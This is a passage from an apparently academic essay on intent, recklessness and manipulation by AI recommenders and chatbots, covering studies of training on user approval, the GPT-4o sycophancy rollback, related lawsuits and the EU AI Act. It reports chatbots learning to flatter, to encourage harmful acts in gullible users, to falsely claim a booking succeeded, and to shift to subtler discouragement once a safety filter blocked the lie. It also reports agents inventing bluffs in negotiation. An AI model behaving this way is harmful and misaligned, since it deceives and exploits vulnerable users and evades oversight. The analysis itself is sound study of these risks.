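Whether an agent intends the side effects it foresees depends on the definition of intent. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it does not. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he intends only to get the money. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on legal sources and adds oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent regards as practically certain. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. Ashton judges this certainty on the assumption that the plan succeeds, so the man obliquely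 intends the deaths even if his bomb is unreliable. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often through side effects than by aiming at it. If the planner's model predicted that people will almost certainly be agitated over nothing if B keeps them watching, the planner would obliquely intend their agitation, which is similar to acting with knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. If the model predicted only a serious risk of agitation, the closest legal category would be recklessness.

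Ashton's definition of direct intent makes it hard to keep these cases apart. It has four conditions:

- The agent could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the act could cause the result.
- Either it aims at the result, or some alternative was less likely to cause it.

The second half of the last condition, which he calls "implicit aim", is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that B will agitate Mina over nothing, and a 1% chance that A will. Because A was less likely to agitate her, a system that shows B meets all four conditions and counts as *directly intending* to agitate her over nothing. By the same reasoning, the roofer who throws a slate without looking intends to hit a passer-by, because he could have carried it down the ladder. Ashton asks whether the condition is too strong and answers that courts infer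 aims this way, for example when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But the harm in that example is close to certain, whereas the condition also treats recklessness as intent when the harm is only a risk.

### Three other recommenders

A *one-session system* counts only the minutes Mina watches this morning. It picks A, which holds her for 10 minutes, over B, which holds her for 8, and it has no incentive to affect her mood in the evening. Carroll and colleagues note that systems that plan over longer periods have more opportunities to manipulate, because nobody becomes addicted in one step. But a short horizon doesn't protect Mina for long. If B held her for 11 minutes, the one-session system would pick it and leave her just as agitated, although her agitation would play no part in the choice. The company can also bring back the longer horizon by retraining the system every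 month and keeping whichever version earns the most over a year. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues reported that many platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait. They thought the switch might allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

A *habitual system* makes no predictions. During training it tried both videos on thousands of people, and software strengthened whichever choice led to more minutes over both sessions. Now it shows B to people like Mina. The incentive was there in training, but it is much less clear that the system intends anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition applies to agents with beliefs about causes, and this system may have none. Ashton thinks such systems still plan implicitly, because later rewards have shaped their earlier choices.

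Ward and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't depend on beliefs. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. Suppose the morning news has already agitated Mina before she opens the app. The planner now switches to A, because A brings 25 minutes and B brings 23. The habitual system still shows B, so by this test it did not intend to agitate her. But if its engineers let it keep learning from people who arrive agitated, it will eventually switch too. The test's result therefore depends on whether we apply it to the finished rule or to the process that produced it. The influence-centred view avoids this problem, since either way the system shows B because of what B does to people.

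An *estimator* plans over both sessions, as the planner does, and also predicts how likely each video is to agitate the user over nothing. Its engineers might have trained it on surveys that ask people a day later whether a video upset them for no good reason. Suppose its estimate is 70% for B and 10% for A. The system scores each video by its minutes minus *w* times the risk, where *w* is a weight that the engineers set:

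- Score of A = 20 − 0.1*w*
- Score of B = 23 − 0.7*w*

The two scores are equal when *w* is 5. When *w* is 10, A scores higher, 19 to 16. But the engineers have set *w* to 0, so the system shows Mina B even though it has calculated that B will probably agitate her over nothing.

| System | What it shows Mina | Does it intend to agitate her? | Does it estimate the risk of agitating her over nothing? |
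|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | B | Yes | No |
| One-session system | A | No | No |
| Habitual system | B | Not if intent requires beliefs about causes | No |
| Estimator | B | Yes | Yes, but gives it no weight |

Only the estimator resembles a person who is reckless in the legal sense, because it has the relevant information when it chooses but doesn't use it. The planner is more like a man who guilt-trips his sister and can see that he is upsetting her, but has never considered whether she has reason to be upset.

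The weight doesn't have to be exactly zero, though. With a weight of 1, B still scores higher, 22.3 to 19.9, and people who take reckless risks usually mind them a little. Legal recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and judging that requires a standard from outside the system. For this reason, Ashton thinks programmers will often find it harder to prevent recklessness than intent. They also need to rank harms, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is much less serious than a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Software also repeats its risks. If a video has a 1% chance of seriously upsetting each viewer, and the viewers' reactions are independent, showing it to 300 people gives about a 95% chance of seriously upsetting at least one.

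*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using an AI system's internal risk assessments in the Hand formula, an American test for negligence. Under this formula, it is unreasonable to omit a precaution if its burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent. In Mina's case, the precaution is to show A, which reduces viewing by three minutes and the risk by 60 percentage points. It is worth taking if agitating someone over nothing is worse than losing five minutes of her time on the app. Most people would say that it is, but the system's estimates can't settle this, and recklessness also requires a gross departure from acceptable conduct.

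*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses when developers are reckless in giving AI agents a particular attitude to risk, but it offers no general threshold either. It suggests that users take some responsibility when they make an informed choice of a system with a given attitude to risk. That may be reasonable for an investment program with a stated level of caution. It is less reasonable for a risk of manipulation, which users often can't see.

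### What would show disregard in a real system

Real systems seldom have a weight labelled *w* that an inspector can read, but an inspector could vary the risk and see whether the system's choices change. For example, the inspector might give the recommender pairs of videos that should hold a user equally long, one about a real danger and the other about an imaginary one. If the system favours neither, even when the imaginary danger is made much more frightening, its choices do not respond to the risk.

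This isn't enough to show disregard, because the habitual system would behave the same way. As with the roofer, we also need to know whether the system had any information about the risk.

Ashton quotes an English trial judge who reminded jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. He thinks we can do something like this with an algorithm. It would be easy with the estimator, because anyone with access can print out the number it estimates. But Carroll and colleagues note that many systems have no explicit model of the world to inspect. They have some hope for research on the internal workings of such systems. In one study they cite, programs trained to play capture-the-flag had patterns of internal activity that matched the status of the flag. In another, language models trained only on written records of a board game had learned to model the positions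 on the board.

An inspector could look for something similar in a recommender by checking whether its internal activity predicts which users will later say that a video upset them for no good reason. But a system can contain information that isn't available to the part that chooses videos. Owning an unread book about asbestos doesn't make a person aware of the danger in his ceiling. The evidence would be stronger if the system used the same information for something else, such as deciding which users to survey, or if a small change to the system made its recommendations depend on that information.

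The inspector must also look for the right information. To predict Mina's evening, a planner has to represent her agitation in some form, but it doesn't have to represent whether she has any reason to be agitated. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a system's concepts may differ so much from people's that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anyone's state of mind.

Together, the two kinds of evidence distinguish several cases:

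| Does the system represent the risk? | What happens to its choices as the risk rises? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | Someone who hasn't noticed the risk |
| Yes | Nothing | Someone who has noticed and doesn't care |
| Yes | It avoids the riskier video only if that costs it hardly any minutes | Someone who cares a little, and may still be reckless |
| Yes | It favours the riskier video | Someone who looks for people who are easily upset |

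The case in the last row could arise if a system learned that people who get upset over nothing watch the longest, and used its estimate to find them. It would then be pursuing what makes its influence manipulative, which would make it much more like Iago.

Methods that explain a system by its goals may miss the recklessness in the second row. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent's current actions by the situations they help to bring about. Such an explanation could reveal that a recommender is working towards a long evening session, but it would not include a risk that plays no part in the recommender's choice.

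If disregarding a risk requires representing it, a company can avoid the charge of recklessness by removing the representation. Sometimes this also helps users. Carroll and colleagues describe systems designed to choose as if their output had no effect on the user's state. Such a system would expect 18 minutes from B and 20 from A, so it would show Mina A and spare her the harm from B. But if B held her for 11 minutes in the morning, the system would expect 21 minutes from B and show it, with no way of detecting the harm. Deleting the estimate from the estimator would be worse, because the system would still exploit Mina's mood and would lose only the information that could protect her.

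This kind of ignorance does not reduce blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. The measure compares how likely a bad outcome was under the chosen act and under an alternative, and reduces the difference if the alternative had drawbacks of its own. If the estimates of 70% and 10% are right, the difference between B and A is 0.6, whether or not the system has calculated it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always take these probabilities from the agent's own beliefs. They judge a doctor who is too lazy to read a drug warning by what he would have believed had he read it. This is closer to a negligence standard, and it is hard to apply to software because, as Ashton says, jurors have a good sense of what other people should know, but not of what an algorithm should.

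### Can a program disregard someone it owes nothing?

An app that suggests country walks might download the pollen count with the weather forecast and never use it. Like the estimator, the app has information about a risk and gives it no weight, but nobody would say that it disregards people with hay fever. According to this objection, disregarding a risk means giving it less weight than one should. A program has no duty to care about anyone, so the estimator is no more reckless than the app.

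The objection is even more forceful if "reckless" means practically indifferent, as Duff uses it, since no recommender could care about Mina.

A reply could draw on *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* by the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch (2019), which asks whether criminal law could ever apply to an AI system itself when no person is at fault. In Ashton's summary of their view, people are culpable when their behaviour shows insufficient regard for interests or norms that the law protects. An AI system might show such disregard if it has goals, gathers information, forms strategies, is aware of its legal requirements and breaches them anyway. Abbott and Sarch set aside other differences between machine and human reasoning because the two can function similarly whether or not machines "think".

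This suggests a difference between the estimator and the walking app, which has no requirement about pollen. Suppose the estimator's engineers have programmed in a rule that it must not agitate people over nothing, along with a score for minutes large enough to override that rule. The system calculates that B will probably break the rule but shows B anyway because of the minutes. "Disregard" is a more natural word here, since the choice goes against a rule in the system. In the original version, where *w* is 0, the system does what its engineers built it to do.

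The reply still doesn't establish that a program owes Mina anything, and a critic can say that the rule binds only the company. Whether Baron needs more depends on what her recklessness condition is for. If it measures how much someone is to blame, the estimator can't satisfy it, because it makes no sense to blame a program. If it helps to identify manipulation, it may be enough that the system has information about the harm and ignores it when choosing videos. In one respect the estimator is a better candidate than the four-year-old who sobs for a second ice cream, because it already has the information that a considerate person would use, and it would show Mina the bicycles if *w* were raised to 10.

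It may be easier to ask about the state of mind of the person who set *w* to 0. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the question of whether to evaluate the human's mental state or the model's when someone hands a controversial decision to an AI system. In a large company, one engineer might have added the risk estimate for a quarterly report, while another, who never reads the report, set the weights, and neither may be reckless. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes ways to assess what a company as a whole knows when it relies on AI systems. It treats a failure to do even minimal checks on such a system as evidence of a gross departure from proper standards. A company whose own software calculates a 70% risk thousands of times a day would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known about the risk.

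## Chatbots trained on users' approval: the system's conduct and the developer's recklessness

The recommender that upset Mina was imaginary, but companies have trained real chatbots on a score much like its minutes of viewing. Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A developer can use these ratings in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a system more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

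Suppose Ravi asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to sell home-made candles. One answer works out how many candles he would have to sell to pay his rent. Another tells him that he is braver than most people. Ravi rates the answer he gets long before he finds out whether his candles sell. If users like him approve of the second answer more often, training makes such answers more common, even if nobody at the company wants flattery or reads the answer.

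It can also pay to treat users differently. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve of honest advice and disapprove of flattery, while the other two do the opposite. Each approval counts as 1 and each disapproval as −1:

- Honest advice for everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96.
- Flattery for everyone scores 2 − 98 = −96.
- Honest advice for the 98 and flattery for the two scores 100.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a chatbot that identifies the two people who will fall for flattery scores highest. But it scores only four points more than an honest one, so it isn't obvious that training would produce this strategy.

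### Two per cent of the clients

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on users' approval would learn to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and scored the answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected the ones the simulated users especially liked or disliked, retrained the chatbot on them, and began again with the new version. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

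| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | He badly wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and wants support | Encourage him |
| Booking | She wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and she can't see this | Claim that it had booked the ticket, talk her out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | He is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
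| Politics | Her question gives away her opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In the initial setup, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy because many real clients would be grateful for a hard truth. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy clients independent people who preferred good advice, and only a few gullible or over-dependent. Even when those few made up just 2% of clients, the chatbot learned to encourage them to do what they wanted, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when these clients' descriptions did not say they were gullible.

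The study used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to the public would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The researchers admit that the advice setting is also artificial, because simulated users who do the harmful thing have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. But the results do not depend on one model, since Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in several versions of Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

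Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real people, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who assess their answers. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid assessors. A model usually has no information about the individual assessor, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many assessors share. But a user may have told it at length about something personal, such as his divorce, which could expose weaknesses particular to him.

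### Remedies that changed the method

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot behaved almost as badly, but it scored better on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Those tests had often missed the problem even before the safety examples were added. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible clients, for example, scored no worse than the original model. Testers who do not come across as gullible will get sensible advice from such a chatbot.

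The other remedy was to have a second language model judge each conversation, so that the researchers could remove the ones it considered harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but the therapy and politics chatbots could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that it had booked the ticket. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, and a user who stays at home may never know that the booking failed.

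The change from lying to hinting resembles the one we looked for in Joan, who might bring up her bad hip and the long winter if an expensive watch failed to make her nephew feel guilty. But Joan would be changing her own method, whereas the researchers trained one chatbot without the filter and another with it, and each learned what worked under its own conditions. The change is therefore evidence about the training process, which produced another way to get the same reward, and only weak evidence about what either chatbot was trying to do.

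### The reasons the chatbot wrote down

Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning, hidden from the client, before it replied. They had trained this chatbot in the therapy setting with 10% gullible clients and without written reasoning. They then gave it the same client twice, described once as gullible and once as independent.

In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the client's well-being, sometimes after misreading what he had said. Quite often it proposed to deceive or manipulate him for his own good. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. Its reasoning almost never led to better advice.

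If we take this reasoning at face value, even a strict-intent theorist could call some of the replies manipulative, because the chatbot planned to mislead the client. But if the chatbot sincerely took encouragement to be good for him, Noggle's account would clear it of manipulation in the replies that merely encourage him, just as it clears Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs are ideal whenever they serve his interests. Training would then have made the chatbot innocent by corrupting its standards, which is a good reason to doubt that we should use those standards to judge whether it manipulated him.

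But Williams and colleagues warn against taking the reasoning at face value, because other researchers have found that what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. They speculate that the model had learned the excuses it gives to clients and was reproducing them in its reasoning. The text is weak evidence either way, like Joan's statement that she is simply fond of her nephew. It would be unfair to treat the passages about deception as a confession while dismissing those about the client's welfare as an excuse.

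### Approval as an aim

The chatbot's conduct is better evidence than what it writes. Training gave it an incentive to win approval, but that doesn't show that approval is its aim. Like the recommender that acted out of habit, it may encourage gullible clients without predicting that they will approve. In the therapy setting it also gives only one reply, so it has no later replies to plan for. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

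An influence-centred theorist does not have to settle this. Users who believe the booking chatbot has bought a ticket give it a thumbs up, which is why it says it has bought one. Their false belief helps to explain the chatbot's behaviour, just as customers' failure to notice the ticked box explains the design of Leila's web page.

Disregard of risk is easier to show here than with the recommenders, because the therapy chatbot seems to have information about the risk. It discourages an independent client from doing what it encourages a gullible client to do. However, the chatbot may have learned a separate response to each kind of client without representing the harm to the gullible one. To rule this out, researchers would have to look for signs of information about that harm in the chatbot's internal activity while it talks to the gullible client.

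### An update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, none of which the company had intended.

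OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

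In terms of the imaginary estimator, the engineers left the weight *w* above zero but added to the competing incentives until *w* was too small to outweigh them. The company's rules discouraged flattery, so this was also a real version of the case in which a system has a rule and a score large enough to override it.

OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", but it may not have meant this literally. Its explanation includes no comparison like the one between gullible and independent clients, so we can't tell whether the model had information about harm that it failed to use. Klenk's functional account doesn't depend on this. If training favoured flattering answers because people liked them, the function of those answers was to please, whether or not they gave anyone a reason.

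OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help Ravi if someone asked him about the candles a year later. But as Carroll and colleagues warned about recommenders, measuring over a longer period can also reward slower manipulation. A lonely man who has come to depend on a chatbot may report for years that he is satisfied.

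### What OpenAI knew before the release

We asked whether the system had an aim and disregarded the means it used to achieve it. We also have to ask whether anyone at the developer knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway.

According to OpenAI, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

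The users' trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Ravi would have liked the update too. A chatbot that has learned to flatter will do well in any trial that asks people whether they enjoyed talking to it.

OpenAI's conduct fits negligence better than recklessness, since a careful company that had been discussing flattery would have tested for it. The best argument for recklessness is that OpenAI knew about the general risk, received a warning and overrode it. But consciously disregarding a risk requires recognising it as a risk of roughly the harm in question. The warning was about tone, and by OpenAI's account nobody connected the odd tone with encouraging angry or impulsive users.

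This verdict rests on the company's own account and could change if, for example, internal messages showed that someone did make the connection. Williams and colleagues had published their warning about five months earlier, and they thank OpenAI for free access to its models, but that doesn't show that the people who approved the update had read the paper.

OpenAI's reaction also counts against indifference in Duff's sense. The company began to undo the update within days of noticing the problem, like the suitor who stops when he sees that his companion is uncomfortable. But the update flattered everyone, so many people could notice the problem. If it had flattered only a few vulnerable users, as in the experiment, the company could have taken much longer to notice.

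### After the company's own warning

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that flattery could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and acknowledged that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures looked good. After that, it could not claim to be unaware of the danger.

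This does not make OpenAI reckless in every later case. It had gone back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it considered more balanced. A prosecutor or plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI knew of a substantial risk in the version people were using. It is also hard to judge whether a risk is substantial when a product has so many users. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If a model seriously misled one in 100,000 of them, the risk to each person would be tiny, but it would mislead 5,000 people.

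Lawsuits about GPT-4o now depend partly on what the company knew. Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, took her own life in July 2025, two months after OpenAI's statement. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that her mother's complaint alleges Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months without the company intervening. Futurism's *These Logs of ChatGPT Allegedly Driving a Suicidal Woman to Her Death* adds that the chatbot sometimes suggested helplines but that, according to the suit, nobody at OpenAI ever reviewed the conversations.

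Austin Gordon died in November 2025 after long, intimate exchanges with ChatGPT. Harrison Dupré reports in *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* that his mother accuses OpenAI of "conscious and depraved indifference". CBS News, in *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, quotes her lawyers as writing that Gordon "was manipulated, deceived and encouraged to suicide" as a result of a programming choice. The accusation does not require the chatbot to have intentions, because it treats the chatbot's conduct as manipulation and faults the company for its choice. OpenAI called the death tragic and said that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. If it had, a court would have to decide whether those efforts were so inadequate that continuing to offer the model was still a gross departure from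 proper conduct.

The most specific allegations about what OpenAI knew come from a woman suing as Jane Doe. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of her complaint. She says GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions, for instance by telling him he was "a level 10 in sanity" when his family wanted him to see a doctor. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated safety system closed his account over suspected activity involving mass-casualty weapons. An employee reviewed the closure the next day, judged it a mistake and reopened the account. In November, Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her and that ChatGPT was making his delusions worse. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing.

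If these allegations are true, leaving the account open after the November warning looks much more like recklessness than reopening it did. The employee who reopened the account may have sincerely concluded that the man was harmless. That would be a serious misjudgment, but a person who believes there is no risk isn't consciously disregarding one. By November, someone at OpenAI had allegedly read a warning about a particular man and what the chatbot was doing to him, and had agreed that it was serious.

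| When | What the company knew | What it did | Closest mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, by OpenAI's account | Flattery was a general risk, and some testers found the update slightly off | Released the update because users liked it | Negligence |
| After its statement of 2 May 2025 | Flattery could endanger users who wanted personal advice | Went back to an earlier GPT-4o and promised better tests | Recklessness, if it knew that the risk was still substantial and did far too little about it |
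| November 2025, if Doe's allegations are true | ChatGPT was reportedly worsening one man's delusions while he stalked her | Acknowledged her report but left his account open | Recklessness towards her and probably him |

OpenAI contests its liability in these cases. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in 2025 after he took his own life at 16, and OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). A California court is handling many of the claims together, and by June 2026 there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but he decided only that it could continue alongside a related state case (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

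OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, but new suits have followed. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two plaintiffs who say that months of "psychological manipulation" by ChatGPT made them psychotic. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot's design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

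### Recklessness borrowed from the designer

We might divide Baron's two conditions between the chatbot and its designers, since it is easier to say what a company knew than what a chatbot disregards. A chatbot would then manipulate its users if it aimed to win their approval, or at least had a function that resembled this aim, and its designers were reckless in taking too little care over how it did so.

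Suppose two companies release chatbots that give Ravi the same flattering answer for the same reason. One company tested thoroughly for flattery but missed it, and the other never tested. On this proposal, oddly, only the second chatbot manipulates him, although he could find no difference between the two conversations. That may be acceptable if manipulating is like lying, since the same words can be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another. But a liar's state of mind guides his words, whereas the designers may never have heard of Ravi or his candles. It seems better to ask what the chatbot did to Ravi and, separately, whether its designers are to blame.

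"Too little care" describes negligence, not recklessness. By a negligence standard, OpenAI might already have been at fault in April 2025. To justify that standard, we have to explain why a company that did not notice the risk should be held responsible for its chatbot's influence.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intention could leave nobody liable for what the programs do. They would therefore hold the people who design, train and use these programs to a standard of reasonable care, even where a person acting directly would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. They argue that nobody should face a lower standard because they used a program instead of an employee.

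Ayres and Balkin illustrate this with defamation. A chatbot asked to list another person's crimes may invent some. It makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin compare it to a badly designed product, and they think it is a mistake to compare it to a careless journalist, because it doesn't investigate anything. The chatbot's designers should choose the training material with care, test the system, filter harmful output and fix new problems as they appear, even if they warn users. The same duties make sense for flattery, and they resemble what OpenAI promised after the April update.

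In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court required recklessness so that people would not be too frightened to speak. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They also don't think the public's interest in a program's output calls for a more lenient standard, since the public's interest in hearing speech does not protect a person who recklessly defames a public figure.

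They are right that programs can't be frightened, but they want to regulate the people behind them, who can be. A company that fears lawsuits over emotional dependence might stop its chatbot from talking to a widower about his grief. Still, under a standard of reasonable care, a court can count the comfort he would lose as a drawback of the precaution. OpenAI can also test a model on thousands of conversations before release, while a tenant writing an angry letter to his landlord has to guess how a judge would read it.

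Ayres and Balkin also suggest that the law presume that AI programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of what they do. This proposal is harder to defend. The rule they cite for people covers only consequences a person knows to be certain or substantially certain. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will foreseeably encourage somebody to make a terrible decision. If the law treats the chatbot as intending this, it no longer distinguishes aiming at a harm from risking it, which was also the problem with Ashton's "implicit aim". The presumption is also unnecessary if the designers already owe a duty of care.

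OpenAI rejects the comparison with a badly designed product. In response to lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November 2026 the company was again asking for dismissal, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If courts accept the argument, plaintiffs could still allege ordinary negligence, but they couldn't rely on the legal rules for defective products.

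### Treating a chatbot's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person or blaming it. The developer or another human party would still be responsible. Courts attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and hold people to contracts they signed as a joke. Gervais and Nay therefore think that the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they have no minds, for which they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example, misunderstands how the law uses intention.

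Gervais and Nay propose five factors to consider:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it operates in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people

Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show that the first two can apply to current systems. In one, an AI agent had to set up a piece of server software while files went missing and permissions failed. It often changed its approach, and sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never replaced the objective with a different one. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. Another AI system, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments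 with little human guidance, so it would be good for other researchers to repeat them.

The negotiation is relevant to manipulation because the agents chose deception as a means to an aim that people had given them. The server experiment shows less about a chatbot like GPT-4o, because an agent that keeps working on its assigned task is doing what someone asked. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that nobody told to seek approval will keep seeking it when one kind of flattery fails.

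The other three factors are that many people relied on GPT-4o for personal advice, its behaviour was hard to explain, and some of its users were vulnerable. These are strong reasons for a company to be careful, but they don't concern purpose. They would apply equally to an unreliable heart monitor that nobody fully understands, and we wouldn't say that the monitor intends to mislead the patient. Gervais and Nay could answer that they are only deciding when to attribute intention for legal purposes. In that case it would be clearer to say that the company owed its users more care, as Ayres and Balkin do.

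The two positions are closer than their disagreement over intention suggests, since both hold people responsible and neither would punish a machine. They differ most clearly when a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose its chatbot still learns to keep a lonely woman talking by turning her against her friends. By Ayres and Balkin's standard for designers, the company is not at fault. Gervais and Nay could compare the chatbot to an employee who does wrong in the course of his work, for which the employer can be liable without being at fault. This would compensate the woman, but a legislature could achieve the same by making companies pay for such harm regardless of fault, without deciding whether the chatbot's conduct was intentional.

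Gervais and Nay are more persuasive about developers' recklessness. They argue that as evidence builds up about how AI systems pursue objectives, developers can no longer claim they hadn't noticed the danger, and conduct that was once negligent becomes reckless. But the evidence has to concern the specific risk at issue. Everyone who releases a chatbot knows it may behave unpredictably. That general knowledge doesn't make them reckless, just as knowing that roofs can be dangerous doesn't make every roofer reckless. If Doe is telling the truth, OpenAI's knowledge became more specific between April and November 2025, which strengthened the case against it.

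They also point to the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, under which someone who deliberately avoids finding out a fact can count as knowing it. The doctrine would cover a company that suspects its chatbot is exploiting vulnerable users and cancels the study that would confirm it. But the *Model Penal Code* version applies only to people who are aware of a high probability that the fact exists. A company that has never considered what its chatbot is learning from users' approval is not wilfully blind, and would be liable only under a rule that required it to check.

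## The European ban on manipulative AI: objective or effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban may apply even to a company that never checked what its chatbot was learning. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) divides the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

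- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban covers both providers, who supply systems, and deployers, who use them professionally.
- The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
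- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant.

### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The ban seems to require a purpose where it says "purposefully" but not where it says "effect". The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 included both "purposefully" and "effect", and both words remain in the final text.

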